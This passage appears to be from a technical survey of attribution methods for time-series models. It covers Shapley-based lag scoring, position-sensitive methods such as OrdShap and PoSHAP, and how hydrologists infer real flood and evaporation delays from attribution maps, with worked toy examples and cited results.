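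Training a special model is unnecessary if an existing one already accepts gaps. Time-series foundation models are large networks pretrained on many different series, which can then forecast a new series without further training. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, explain two of them, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, on hourly electricity demand in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. They withhold inputs in four ways:

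- To hide the oldest values, they shorten the input window.
- To hide more recent values from Chronos-2, they mark them as missing, which the model handles with a dedicated symbol.
- To hide more recent values from TabPFN-TS, which treats the series as a table, they delete the rows.
- To hide a covariate, they leave it out.

The players are four blocks of past demand and three covariates, which gives 128 coalitions. Neither model can run when all seven players are hidden, so the forecast for that coalition is the average demand over roughly the past year. One explanation takes about 5 seconds for Chronos-2 and 6 minutes for TabPFN-TS. The next table gives each player's share of the total absolute SHAP values over a year of day-ahead forecasts.

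| Input | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, lags 1–24 hours | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Demand, lags 25–168 | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Demand, lags 169–672 | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| Demand, older than 672 hours | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| Holidays, temperature and sunshine | 10.8% | 13.0% |

Hertel and colleagues conclude that recent demand is important, since the last day counts almost as much as the whole distant past. For Chronos-2, whose window can hold 8,192 hours, the last day's share per hour is about 300 times that of the oldest block. The similar totals may also reflect redundancy. Every block contains the daily cycle, so each can partly stand in for the others, and Shapley values divide the credit for shared information among the blocks that contain it. The scores therefore do not show whether Chronos-2 uses the distant past when the recent weeks are available. Testing this would take two model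 runs, one with the oldest block and one without it, keeping everything else present.

Hertel and colleagues checked the explanations against what engineers know about demand. The models forecast lower demand on holidays and higher demand when a cold day got colder, which suggests that they use the covariates sensibly. The researchers did not do an equivalent check on how the explanations divide credit among the four past periods, where redundancy matters most.

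### Scoring the lags of a single series

The autocorrelation function measures how strongly a series correlates with its own past at each lag, and the partial autocorrelation function measures the correlation that remains after accounting for the lags in between. Both describe the data, not a forecasting model. *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado, 2026) proposes counterparts for any model that forecasts a series from its own past values.

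The autorelevance function scores one lag at a time:

1. Predict the value at lag h from all the other lags with a linear regression. Cardenas and colleagues call the result a ghost value.
2. Put the ghost value in place of the real one and run the forecaster again.
3. Average the squared change in the forecast over a test period. Alternatively, average the increase in the squared error.

This is leave-one-out with conditional removal, so it measures the information that each lag provides and the others don't. In the repeating forecaster, the ghost value for lag 1 is 0.9 times the value at lag 2. Lag 1 therefore scores 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, the average squared change in the forecast, and lag 2 scores 0. The method always identifies the most important lag in this example, but that lag's score shrinks as the correlation grows, to 0.02 at a correlation of 0.99. If a model averaged two nearly identical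 lags, both would score close to zero.

The partial autorelevance function avoids this by computing Shapley values over all sets of lags, with the reduction in squared error as the payoff. It then divides the values by their total so they add up to 1. If lag 1 determined the outcome exactly and missing values were replaced by their conditional averages, the scores in the example would be 0.595 and 0.405. Owen and Prieur derived the same division for the share of variance that each input explains. The similar names can mislead, because the classical partial autocorrelation removes what a lag shares with the lags in between, whereas the partial autorelevance function divides the shared part among the lags.

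For the Shapley version, Cardenas and colleagues also tried filling a missing lag with the forecaster's own one-step-ahead forecast of it. This did about as well as linear regression on simple linear series and better on nonlinear ones. The method only works if the forecaster is good, since a poor one fills the gaps with noise.

They tested the functions on series with known lags. The first followed

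y(t) = 0.4 y(t−1) − 0.5 y(t−3) + noise

Both functions gave the highest scores to lags 1 and 3, for both a classical statistical model and an LSTM. This is an easy case for redundancy, because neighbouring values in the series have a correlation of only 0.42. In a nonlinear series built from lags 1, 12 and 13, the functions identified those three lags when the forecaster was a neural network.

The real-data test used monthly international airline passenger numbers from 1949 to 1960, with the trend and yearly cycle removed. For the classical model, the functions highlighted lags 1, 12 and 13, as expected from decades of work on these data. For a neural network, they also highlighted lag 9. The network's reported test error was lower than the classical model's (0.510 against 0.572), although Cardenas and colleagues describe it as the weaker forecaster. The series has only 144 observations,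 so the test period is too short to tell whether lag 9 is a real pattern or noise that the network learned.

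## Separating an event's effect from the effect of its position

Even an exact attribution map does not show whether an event mattered for what it was or for when it came. Take two invented models that predict the length of a hospital stay from a patient's last six events:

- Model 1 adds 1 to the prediction if the record contains a glucose test.
- Model 2 adds 1 only if the glucose test is one of the last two events.

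If the test came fifth, it has a SHAP value of 1 in both models. If it had come second, Model 1 would have made the same prediction and Model 2 a lower one.

### Reordering the record

Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025) propose *OrdShap*, an attribution method that moves events within a sequence. Their motivating example is an intensive-care patient whose stay a model predicted would last less than three days. When they shuffled the patient's tests and medications without adding or removing any, the model often predicted three days or more.

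The Shapley value already averages over orders, but these are the orders in which players join the game. An event that joins late still keeps its place in the sequence. OrdShap rearranges the sequence itself:

1. Put the events in a random order.
2. Compute every event's Shapley value for that order. A placeholder takes the place of each missing event.
3. Repeat for other orders. The score of event i at position ℓ is its average Shapley value over all orders that put it there.

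For d events, with v(S, σ) as the model's output when the sequence has order σ and only the events in S are present, the score is

$$\gamma_{i,\ell} = \frac{1}{(d-1)!}\sum_{\sigma:\ i \text{ at } \ell}\ \sum_{S \ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(d-|S|)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S,\sigma) - v(S\setminus\{i\},\sigma)\bigr]$$

The result is a table with one row per event and one column per position. Positions count from the oldest event, so a later position means a shorter lag. Two numbers summarise each row. Value importance is the row's average, and position importance is the slope of the straight line that best fits the row:

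$$\bar\gamma_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{\ell}\gamma_{i,\ell}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\sum_\ell (\ell-\bar\ell)(\gamma_{i,\ell}-\bar\gamma_i)}{\sum_\ell (\ell-\bar\ell)^2}$$

A positive slope means the event raises the output more when it comes later. In Model 1 the glucose test scores 1 at all six positions, so its value importance is 1 and its position importance is 0. In Model 2 it scores 0 at the first four positions and 1 at the last two, which gives a value importance of 0.33 and a position importance of 0.23 per place.

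### A hat and a bag

An event's effect can also depend on whether it comes before or after another event. In a two-item version of an example by Hill and colleagues, someone draws a hat and a bag from a pile. The payoff is 3 if the bag comes first, because the hat can then go in it, and 0 otherwise. The observed order is hat, then bag.

In this order the payoff is 0 whether both items are present, one or neither. The ordinary Shapley values are therefore 0 and 0, the same as for a model that ignores both items. In the other order, both items together earn 3 and either one alone earns nothing, so each gets 1.5. With only two orders, each OrdShap score comes from a single order:

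| Item | Score at position 1 | Score at position 2 | Value importance | Position importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +1.5 |
| Bag | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | −1.5 |

The hat is worth more when it comes later, and the bag when it comes earlier.

The original example has six items in this order: three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves. Each hat after the bag earns 3, and the gloves earn nothing without a left-hand one. The definitions give each hat a position importance of +0.3 and the bag −0.9. The paper's discussion describes the hats' coefficient as strongly negative, which contradicts its formula. The conference slides by Hill and colleagues match the formula, with a positive score meaning more importance later in the sequence.

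### What the value importances add up to

The value importances of the hat and the bag sum to 1.5, although the observed payoff is 0. Unlike the usual efficiency rule, OrdShap's makes value importances sum to the payoff averaged over all orders, here (0 + 3)/2, minus the payoff with every event missing. They therefore explain the model's average output for shuffled versions of a record, which can be far from its output for the record itself.

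Hill and colleagues prove that value importance is a Sanchez-Bergantiños value, a concept from game theory for games in which a coalition's payoff depends on the order of its members. When a player joins a coalition, this value averages the player's contribution over every position the player could take in the order. It is the only value that satisfies versions of the four Shapley axioms adapted to ordered games.

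An older alternative, the Nowak-Radzik value, always puts the new player last. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) compares it with the Sanchez-Bergantiños value in a game that has a nonzero value only for one particular order of all the players. The Nowak-Radzik value gives all the credit to the last player in that order, while the Sanchez-Bergantiños value splits the credit equally. In the two-item example, the hat would get 1.5 and the bag nothing under Nowak-Radzik. Equal credit seems more sensible, because the bag is as necessary as the hat.

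The axioms apply to value importance only. Position importance summarizes the table by the slope of a straight line, which can miss the pattern. An event that scores 1 in the third and fourth of six places and 0 elsewhere has a slope of 0, although its position matters a great deal.

The two scores also do not fully separate an event's value from its position. Hill and colleagues tested them on random sequences of ten tokens, whose worth depended on the token and, for some, on its place i:

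| Token | Worth at place i | Value importance | Position importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1i² + 2 | 5.85 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.1i² | 3.85 | 1.1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three more tokens had the negative worth of A, B and C. The importances in the table follow from the definitions when the model adds up the tokens' worth and a missing token counts as 0. The ordinary SHAP value of an A in first position is 2.1, almost the same as a C's. OrdShap's two scores distinguished all seven kinds of token, even when the model passed the sum through a nonlinear function, and the existing methods did not. But B has a higher value importance than C, although all of B's worth depends on its position, because value importance is an event's average importance over positions and so includes the average effect of position.

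### Hospital records and film reviews

Hill and colleagues trained transformers on two collections of intensive-care records. MIMIC-III covers more than 60,000 stays at one American hospital, and eICU covers more than 200,000 stays at many. The models read up to 150 codes for tests, drugs and infusions from the first 12 hours and predict either death or a stay of at least three days. Preprocessing removed numerical parts of the codes, such as doses, so an event's value is only which drug or test it was. The experiments therefore cannot show whether OrdShap separates the effect of a high dose from the effect of a late one. A third dataset consists of film reviews, in which each sentence is a player and the model predicts whether the review is positive.

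The first experiment tested position importance on 200 cases per model. It moved the events with the largest scores towards the end of the sequence if their scores were positive and towards the start if they were negative. If the scores are right, the model should become more confident in its original prediction. The table gives the area under the curve of this confidence as more events are moved, so higher is better.

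| Prediction | Position importance | Best existing method | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, long stay | 0.885 | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| eICU, death | 0.963 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Film reviews | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.870 |

The gains on eICU are large, but the gain on film reviews is about one standard error, probably because sentence order has little effect on whether a review sounds positive. The existing methods are weak baselines, since their scores don't indicate where an event should go. The random scores were all positive, so they only moved events towards the end. Random scores with both signs would have been a fairer control.

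The second experiment tested value importance. One version kept only the top-ranked events and the other removed them. Both then shuffled the sequence and measured how often the model still made its original prediction. If the value-importance scores are good, the model should usually make the same prediction when the top events are kept and rarely when they are removed.

| Prediction | Top events kept: OrdShap | Top events kept: KernelSHAP | Top events removed: OrdShap | Top events removed: KernelSHAP |
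|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, long stay | 0.913 | 0.904 | 0.573 | 0.626 |
| eICU, death | 0.809 | 0.801 | 0.724 | 0.730 |
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.899 | 0.898 | 0.788 | 0.805 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.472 | 0.485 |
| Film reviews | 0.866 | 0.863 | 0.779 | 0.766 |

OrdShap did better in nine of the ten comparisons, but only its lead in removing events for long eICU stays is larger than the standard errors, which range from 0.010 to 0.028. KernelSHAP did better at removing sentences from film reviews, and also in a variant of that test that measured the model's confidence, where it scored 0.703 to OrdShap's 0.717. OrdShap's leads are modest given that the shuffling step should favour it, since it averages over shuffled sequences when it computes its scores. For ranking events by overall importance, KernelSHAP seems nearly as good.

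The stronger case for OrdShap comes from its explanations for single patients. For the patient predicted to have a short stay, KernelSHAP gave a bedside glucose test a high score. OrdShap attributed most of that score to the test's position in the last quarter of the record. Hill and colleagues find this plausible because the test is routine and usually says little about a patient's condition. Potassium chloride, a treatment for potassium deficiency, by contrast had high value importance for a short stay and small, negative position importance. KernelSHAP scored it relatively low because it came late in the record.

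The direction of the glucose effect is less clear than its size. According to the paper, a later test points to a longer stay, and the test's late position also explains its high KernelSHAP score. Positive scores in this example favour a short stay, so the two statements conflict if the high score was positive.

### Comparing records without reordering them

An analyst can also study position by comparing records in which the same event happens to fall in different places. Dickinson and Meyer (2022), in *Positional SHAP (PoSHAP) for Interpretation of machine learning models*, did this for peptides, short chains of amino acids. They trained recurrent networks on peptides of 8 to 10 amino acids to predict properties such as how strongly a peptide binds to a particular immune protein. PoSHAP computes ordinary KernelSHAP values, records each value's position, and averages the values over the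 test set for every combination of amino acid and position.

For one macaque protein, the resulting heat map had high values for serine and threonine at the second position, which matches earlier laboratory experiments. The heat map can depend on the type of model, however. For another property, related to a peptide's size and shape, the network's heat map showed a strong effect of histidine and arginine at the start of the chain. A model built from random decision trees, trained on the same data and only slightly less accurate, did not show this effect. Retraining the networks with different settings barely changed their heat maps.

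Applied to many hat-and-bag records, PoSHAP would give the hat 0 in first place and 1.5 in second, the same as OrdShap, if both orders occur in the data. If the bag never came first, PoSHAP would have nothing to average for that order, while OrdShap would construct it. PoSHAP uses only real sequences, but an event's neighbours may differ systematically between positions. For example, if late glucose tests mostly occur in patients on insulin, and the model's prediction depends on the test and the insulin together, the average score for a late test reflects the insulin as well as the position. PoSHAP also describes the model as a whole, so it cannot show how a different position would have affected the prediction for one patient.

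Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, combine swaps between records with shuffling inside them. Their method, TIME, asks three questions about each feature:

1. Does the model's error rise when the feature's whole history comes from another patient?
2. If so, which window of time accounts for nearly all of that rise? A binary search narrows it down.
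3. Does the error also rise when each patient's own values are shuffled within that window?

Statistical tests at every step limit the share of false findings. The third question is whether the model uses order. Reversing the order of two readings doesn't affect a forecaster that averages them, but it does affect one that uses x(lag 1) − x(lag 2), because a rise becomes a fall. In simulations with known answers, TIME found 93% of the relevant features, and 3.7% of those it selected were irrelevant. A test that swapped one cell at a time found 84%, and 16% of those it selected were irrelevant. Detecting whether order mattered within a window was harder and needed more data.

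Sood and Craven then analysed a network that predicts death in hospital from 48 hours of MIMIC-III data. TIME selected 31 of its 76 features. The important windows were almost always recent, and for some features the order of the values mattered, which suggests that the network responds to trends. A network retrained on only the selected features and windows reached an AUC of 0.836, against 0.838 for the original and an average of 0.801 for random selections. TIME therefore reliably identifies the histories the model needs. But it does not show whether moving an event would raise or lower a prediction, and it assumes that the series are regular, aligned and equal in length, and that each feature has one important window.

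### Impossible histories

OrdShap's main weakness is that many of its shuffled records could never occur. Suppose a record has ten events: five tests and the treatment each one prompted. Only one order in 32 puts every test before its treatment. The other orders carry 31/32 of the weight in the average, and the model's output for them may be as arbitrary as for other implausible inputs. An analyst could restrict the method to plausible orders, but the result that links value importance to the Sanchez-Bergantiños value assumes that every order is included.

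Some reorderings are harmless. Events with the same timestamp have no true order, so *LabTOP* (2025), a model that predicts laboratory results, shuffles them in every round of training to avoid learning an arbitrary order. In tests of *ExBEHRT* (2023), a transformer for hospital records, shuffling the diagnoses, procedures and laboratory tests within each visit left 98–99% of predictions unchanged. Hill and colleagues describe a version of OrdShap that treats each visit as one position, for data grouped into visits.

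That version can also use the visits' actual times. This matters because, as *Put the World Back* (2026) notes, order alone cannot distinguish a lag of an hour from a lag of a week. A position importance of 0.2 per place could mean 0.2 per ten minutes in intensive care and 0.2 per year in a family doctor's records.

Order may also carry little information. *ETH-TraceBench* (2026) trained transformers to classify transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, once with each transaction's events in their true order and once with the events shuffled. The average F1 scores were 0.943 with the true order and 0.953 with shuffled events on one task, and 0.947 and 0.948 on the other, so the true order gave no advantage. Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, predicted emergency admissions of older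 patients in Britain. On held-out patients, a regression without any information on order reached an AUC of 0.733, compared with 0.702 for a network that used the sequence and timing of events. They attribute this to a patient's accumulated conditions mattering more than the order in which they appeared. Both results concern how much information order carries in the data. A network trained on ordered records may still respond to order, and position importance would show this.

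Reordering suits sparse event records better than dense sensor series. Shuffling a year of hourly temperatures destroys the daily cycle, the seasons and the similarity between neighbouring hours, leaving noise that few forecasters were trained on. *EBES* (2024), a benchmark of models for event sequences, shuffled test sequences after training. Order mattered less than expected, but models designed for time series lost more accuracy than models designed for events.

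The method also takes a long time to run. An exact calculation would cover every combination of order and subset, about 3.7 billion for ten events. Hill and colleagues offer two approximations. One samples orders and subsets to estimate the full table of scores. The other is faster but estimates only value and position importance, using two regressions like the one in KernelSHAP.

| Time per explanation | KernelSHAP | OrdShap, two summary scores | OrdShap, full table |
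|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.7 s | 27 s | 23 min |
| eICU, long stay | 0.7 s | 29 s | 41 min |
| Film reviews | 1.9 s | 55 s | 11 min |

Moving one event and leaving everything else in place takes one extra model run per position. In the linear river model from the first section, a storm that brings 20 units of rain adds 2 to the forecast at lag 3, 4 at lag 2 and 10 at lag 1. The storm stays intact, and the new history is plausible as long as the other weather fits. This experiment measures something different from OrdShap. In the record with three hats, moving the bag to the front raises the payoff from 0 to 9, but OrdShap gives the bag only 4.5 in first place because the hats share the credit.

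Models that forecast demand around planned events can include such timing effects directly. In *Lift Out, Kick In*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model demand around holidays and promotions with a learned response curve for each type of event, which covers the time before, during and after it. They added artificial events with known effects to ride-hailing data, and their model's estimates of the future effects had an average error of 0.023, compared with 0.328 when assuming no effect. An analyst can use the curve to see how much an event's influence would change if it came a day later, without shuffling anything else.

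## From the model's timing to real delays

An attribution map shows when a model's inputs mattered to its forecast, but scientists often want to know how long the real system takes to respond, such as how many days pass between heavy rain and a flood. Hydrologists have done the most to infer these delays from attribution maps.

### Sorting floods by timing

Jiang, Bevacqua and Zscheischler (2022), in *River flooding mechanisms and their changes in Europe*, asked what drove the highest flow of each year in European rivers between 1950 and 2020. They started with 1,077 catchments of up to 10,000 km², each with at least 20 years of daily discharge records, and then took five steps:

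1. They trained ten LSTMs per catchment to estimate a day's discharge from precipitation, temperature and day length over 180 days, ending with that same day. Each network left out a different tenth of the record for testing.
2. They kept the 977 catchments with an average Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) above 0.5 on the test data. NSE is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always predicts the average flow. The median was 0.74.
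3. They used Integrated Gradients to score all 540 input cells for each of 53,968 annual peaks, and averaged the scores over the ten networks.
4. They added up each variable's scores over the last seven days and over the 173 days before that, which left six numbers per flood. Dividing these by the sum of their absolute values made large and small floods comparable.
5. They used a clustering algorithm to group floods with similar numbers. They tried two to eight groups and found that three worked best.

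In the largest group, rain from the last seven days contributed most. These floods were typical of west-facing coasts and mountains, such as those of Ireland, Scotland and Norway. In the second group, older rain contributed most, which suggests that the soil was already wet. Many of these floods happened on the north European plain. In the third group, found mainly in northern Europe and the Alps, recent warmth contributed most, which suggests melting snow.

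In *Uncovering Flooding Mechanisms Across the Contiguous United States Through Interpretive Deep Learning* (2022), Jiang, Zheng and colleagues had already found the same three types among 20,908 flow peaks in 160 catchments, using expected gradients instead of Integrated Gradients.

| Flood type | Largest contribution in the European study | Share in Europe | Share in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
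| Recent rain | Precipitation in the last 7 days | 49.9% | 60.9% |
| Earlier rain | Precipitation before that | 34.6% | 29.0% |
| Snowmelt | Temperature in the last 7 days | 15.5% | 10.1% |

A feature ranking would put precipitation first for both types of rain-driven flood, which together make up 84.5% of the European floods and 89.9% of the American ones. The two types call for different warnings, however. When recent rain drives the floods, the warning depends on how good the rain forecast is, but when earlier rain matters more, wet ground can signal the danger well before the last storm arrives.

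The snowmelt floods show that even a correct lag can be incomplete. Their water fell as snow weeks or months earlier, but the largest scores went to the warm days that released it, so the attribution map gives the timing of the melt and not of the snowfall.

A single lag profile per river would also hide differences between floods. In the European study, 52.1% of the catchments had no dominant flood type, so their average profiles would mix floods that built up over months with floods caused by a single storm.

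### How well the flood types hold up

Jiang, Bevacqua and Zscheischler compared their results with four earlier studies that used other methods, such as checking whether floods come at the same time of year as heavy rain, wet soil or snowmelt. In all five studies, snowmelt is the main cause of floods in northern Europe. The results differ for the region from northern France to northern Germany, where two of the earlier studies attribute floods almost exclusively to wet soil, while the neural network results attribute them to wet soil combined with heavy rain. The earlier studies had to estimate soil moisture and included larger catchments, so the comparison does not show which answer is right.

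In the European networks' explanations, the share of snowmelt floods fell by 0.8 percentage points per decade and the share of recent-rain floods rose by 1.1 points, though the evidence for the rise is weaker. One of the earlier studies also found a decline in snowmelt floods. But it found that floods from wet soil had become more common, while the networks' explanations showed a slight decrease that was not statistically significant.

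The choice of a seven-day boundary matters more for individual rivers than for the continent. With a five-day boundary, the shares of the three flood types were 48.9%, 35.8% and 15.3%, almost the same as before. But in more than a fifth of the catchments, the share of recent-rain floods changed by over five percentage points.

*Toward interpretable LSTM-based modeling of hydrological systems* (De la Fuente, Ehsani et al., 2024) introduces HydroLSTM, an LSTM variant with a readable weight for each lag, so it needs no separate attribution method. In 588 US catchments, the weights also fitted the same three types and the regional climate. This makes it less likely that the types are a by-product of gradient-based scores. However, all these studies trained models to predict flow from weather records, and errors from that approach remain possible.

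An LSTM can also shorten the delays it learns. According to Jiang, Bevacqua and Zscheischler, a 90-day window would have led to the same conclusions, because very early inputs have little effect on an LSTM's output. Part of the decline in importance with lag may therefore come from the network rather than the river. De la Fuente and colleagues note that an LSTM normally starts each input window with an empty memory, while groundwater can reflect many years of weather. A delay longer than the window cannot appear in the lag profile.

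### Memory in evaporation

*Learning evaporative fraction with memory* (Zhao, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) used attribution to study how plants draw on stored water. The evaporative fraction is the share of the heat leaving the land surface that goes into evaporating water instead of warming the air. It peaks after rain and falls as the soil dries, and it should fall more slowly where deep roots can reach more water.

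They trained LSTMs on measurements from 90 sites, with 365 days of rain, temperature, sunshine, wind, air dryness and leaf cover as inputs. Shorter windows were less accurate. On a final year withheld at each site, the LSTMs had a median NSE of 0.63, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary neural network with the same inputs, so the LSTM's handling of the sequence helped.

Zhao, Winkler and colleagues then computed expected gradients and calculated what share of the total absolute score came from inputs older than a given number of days. In a grassland example, half of the total came from the last 8 days and 80% from the last 34. In a forest example, the same shares came from the last 41 and 216 days. Across sites, inputs at least a week old accounted for about 65% of the total where roots were deep and 45% where they were shallow.

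As an independent check, Zhao, Winkler and colleagues compared measured rooting depths across seven types of landscape with the time it took the older inputs' share to fall to 50% and to 20%, each at three points of the distribution. Three of the six correlations were statistically significant, and these were strong, between 0.80 and 0.90. But there were only seven data points, and the depths describe plant species in general, not the plants at the measurement sites, so they treat the result as a broad association.

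The model's memory was also longer in wetter, less seasonal climates and in less sandy soils. Forests tend to grow in such places, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of roots from that of climate. Sampling noise also makes every site's memory look somewhat longer than it is, because the noise adds up when absolute scores are summed.

The choice of inputs has a larger effect on how long the model's memory appears to be. The model did not receive soil moisture measurements, so it had to use past weather as a proxy for the water still in the ground. With a sensor at root depth, it might have relied on the latest reading and ignored most of the old rain. Its memory would then have looked short, even with the same root depth.

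### One river, two lag profiles

An invented river makes the problem exact. Its level each day is

level(today) = 0.8 × level(yesterday) + 0.2 × rain(yesterday)

One forecaster applies this formula directly to yesterday's level and yesterday's rain. It gives rain a weight of 0.2 at lag 1 and no weight at older lags.

A second forecaster has no river gauge and sees only rain. Yesterday's level was itself 0.8 times the level of the day before plus 0.2 times that day's rain. Substituting this into the formula gives

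level(today) = 0.64 × level(two days ago) + 0.2 × rain(lag 1) + 0.16 × rain(lag 2)

Repeating the substitution moves the level further into the past and shrinks its weight. After 30 days it is about 0.1%, and the forecast depends almost entirely on rain. The weight of rain at lag ℓ is 0.2 × 0.8^(ℓ−1), and the average lag, weighted by importance, is

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{\infty} \ell \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{\ell-1} = \frac{1}{0.2} = 5 \text{ days}$$

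Suppose that 5 units of rain have fallen every day for a long time, so that the level is also 5. With baselines of 0, the SHAP values are:

| Input | Forecaster with a gauge | Forecaster with rain only |
|---|---|---|
| Rain at lag 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain at lag 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Rain at lag 3 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Rain at lag 4 and older | 0 | 2.56 |
| Level at lag 1 | 4 | not an input |
| Forecast | 5 | 5 |

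Both forecasters are exact, and both sets of SHAP values are correct. In one set, the effect of rain is over after a day, while in the other it takes five days on average. More careful measurements of the river cannot show which lag profile is right, because the profiles describe two ways of getting the same information. One forecaster gets the effect of old rain from the gauge, and the other calculates it from the rain record.

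Other exact forecasters fall in between. If the latest gauge reading is three days old, the best forecast uses that reading and the rain at lags 1 to 3. The average lag for rain is then about 1.9 days. A faster data connection to the gauge would shorten this lag in the model even if the river stayed the same.

The example is a simplified version of a standard tool, the linear reservoir, which is a tank that releases a fixed fraction of its water at each step. De la Fuente and colleagues compare the LSTM to this model. The river in the example follows the equation for a tank that releases 20% a day. If the tank released only 5% a day, the rain-only forecaster's average lag would be 20 days, and 70% of the weight would fall on rain more than a week old, compared with 21% for the first river. If the forecaster also received past discharge, all its weight on rain would fall on lag 1 for both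 rivers. The European flood models did not receive past discharge, which is one reason their lag profiles could separate fast catchments from slow ones.

Networks that receive past discharge seem to use less of the rain record, as the example suggests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an explainable deep learning module based on the LSTM framework*, trained one network for each of 531 American catchments on 30 days of weather and streamflow. A layer in front of the LSTM learned how much of each input to let through. The last five days of streamflow were enough at about three quarters of the stations, and the last ten days of rain were enough at most stations. Over 80% of the catchments fell into a short-term rain category. These figures can't be compared directly with the European ones, which describe only annual peaks and use a longer window. Zhang and colleagues checked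 their layer mainly against gradient scores. The two explanations of the network agreed, but this does not show how fast the catchments respond.

### Proxies and hidden causes

A model can also use an input that has no effect on the outcome but varies with something that does. In the European flood models, for example, day length improved accuracy, mostly in northern Europe, and contributed more to predictions of snowmelt floods than of other floods. Longer days bring more sunshine, which melts snow, but the model received only a number calculated from the date and latitude. That number is also a proxy for everything else that changes with the season.

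Jiang, Bevacqua and Zscheischler considered adding solar radiation, which causes melting more directly than day length does. They warn that Integrated Gradients might give it little importance if day length is also an input, because the two are closely correlated. They therefore kept the number of inputs small, and they state that the scores measure importance to the model, not in the real world.

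A proxy can have a precise and stable lag. Suppose weather fronts reach town B two days after town A. A model that forecasts rain in B will rely on rain in A at lag 2. This lag is the fronts' travel time and is useful for forecasting, but making it rain in A would not make it rain in B. If the fronts began to take another route, this lagged relationship would disappear.

Causes missing from a model's inputs can make a single case hard to interpret. At one evergreen forest site, the evaporation model linked a cold spell in January 2014 to the evaporative fraction in April. Zhao, Winkler and colleagues suggest that the cold may have had a lasting effect on the trees. But a cold January may also go along with deeper frost in the soil or a late spring, and the model did not receive soil temperature or snow depth. The three-month lag is a good reason to examine the trees, but it does not show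 that they need three months to recover.

Even without proxies or hidden causes, a network may not use the true lags. *Temporal Functional Circuits* (2026) generated a series in which each value was 0.6 times the value three steps earlier plus 0.25 times the value twelve steps earlier, plus noise. A trained network's attribution scores recovered these two lags from a window of 96 with an average precision-recall score of 0.44, against 0.07 for random scores. The best training run scored 0.75 and ranked both lags among the top five. The shortfall from a perfect score could come from the attribution method or from the network, which can use other lags because they carry some of the same information.

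### When the value was recorded

A lag in a model is a difference between dates in a table, and these dates can differ from the time of the event. In *A note on leveraging synergy in multiple meteorological data sets* (2021), Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues trained LSTMs on 531 American river basins with three rainfall data sets at once (Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS). In 325 of the basins, Daymet and Maurer agreed better when they shifted Maurer by one day. Such data sets can define a calendar day differently, for example by local time or by universal time.

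Kratzert and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients for each rainfall data set at each lag and averaged them over all basins and a ten-year test period. The networks gave almost no importance to Maurer's value for the current day, but used the current-day values of the other two data sets. This difference comes from how the data sets date rainfall, and the networks had learned to correct for it. Someone who saw only the Maurer profile could therefore wrongly conclude that rain takes at least a day to reach these rivers. Despite the mismatch in dates, the networks with all three data sets reached a median NSE of 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the best single one.

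Daily totals make the timing even less precise. If a storm hits at 11 p.m. on Monday and the river rises at 1 a.m. on Tuesday, the table shows a lag of one day for a delay of two hours. If the storm hits at 1 a.m. and the river rises at 11 p.m. the same day, the table shows no lag for a delay of 22 hours.

Hospital data have the same problem when a record gives the time the laboratory reported a result. If blood is drawn at 6 a.m. and the result is reported at 9 a.m., the result describes the patient's condition three hours before its recorded time. The reporting time is the right one for forecasting, because a forecast cannot use a result that does not exist yet. Someone studying how the illness develops needs the time of the blood draw. A data set that keeps both times can serve both purposes.

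### Granger tests, distributed lags and interventions

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims from applied papers, such as that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution score, or that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. Attribution methods support neither claim without strong extra assumptions. Interpreting attributions causally requires a separate, explicit causal model. Three established approaches provide some of what a causal reading needs.

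*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* defines Granger causality in terms of prediction, so that X Granger-causes Y if adding X's history to Y's own history makes forecasts of Y more accurate. In a Granger test, the analyst fits one model with only the past of Y and another that adds the past of X, then checks whether the second has significantly smaller errors. In the river example, yesterday's rain passes the test, but rain from two days ago adds nothing once the model has yesterday's level and yesterday's rain.

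A Granger test statistically compares models fitted with and without the input, whereas attribution scores describe a single model. The test does not rule out hidden causes, so rain in town A would pass a Granger test for rain in town B because it improves the forecast, even if a hidden cause produces the rain in both towns.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods* requires a lag to score zero if it adds nothing once the others are known. This rule makes a similar distinction inside the model, because it leaves only direct links to the forecast. Some methods break it. In one test, the forecast used only the newer of two correlated values. KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP correctly gave the older value a score of 0, but ShapTime gave it 1.27. Even correct lists of direct links would differ between the two river forecasters. The list would include rain at lag 1 for the forecaster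 with a gauge and rain at every lag for the other.

A distributed-lag model estimates the effect of each lag directly:

$$y(t) = a + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\beta_\ell\, x(t-\ell) + \text{control variables} + \text{error}$$

Each β is the estimated effect of x on y after ℓ steps, with the other terms held fixed. The β's add up to the total effect of a lasting one-unit increase in x. In the river example, without yesterday's level as an input, the β's are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on. They add up to 1, so one extra unit of rain every day eventually raises the level by one unit. The Koyck transformation, from economics, converts between this long form and the short form that includes yesterday's level.

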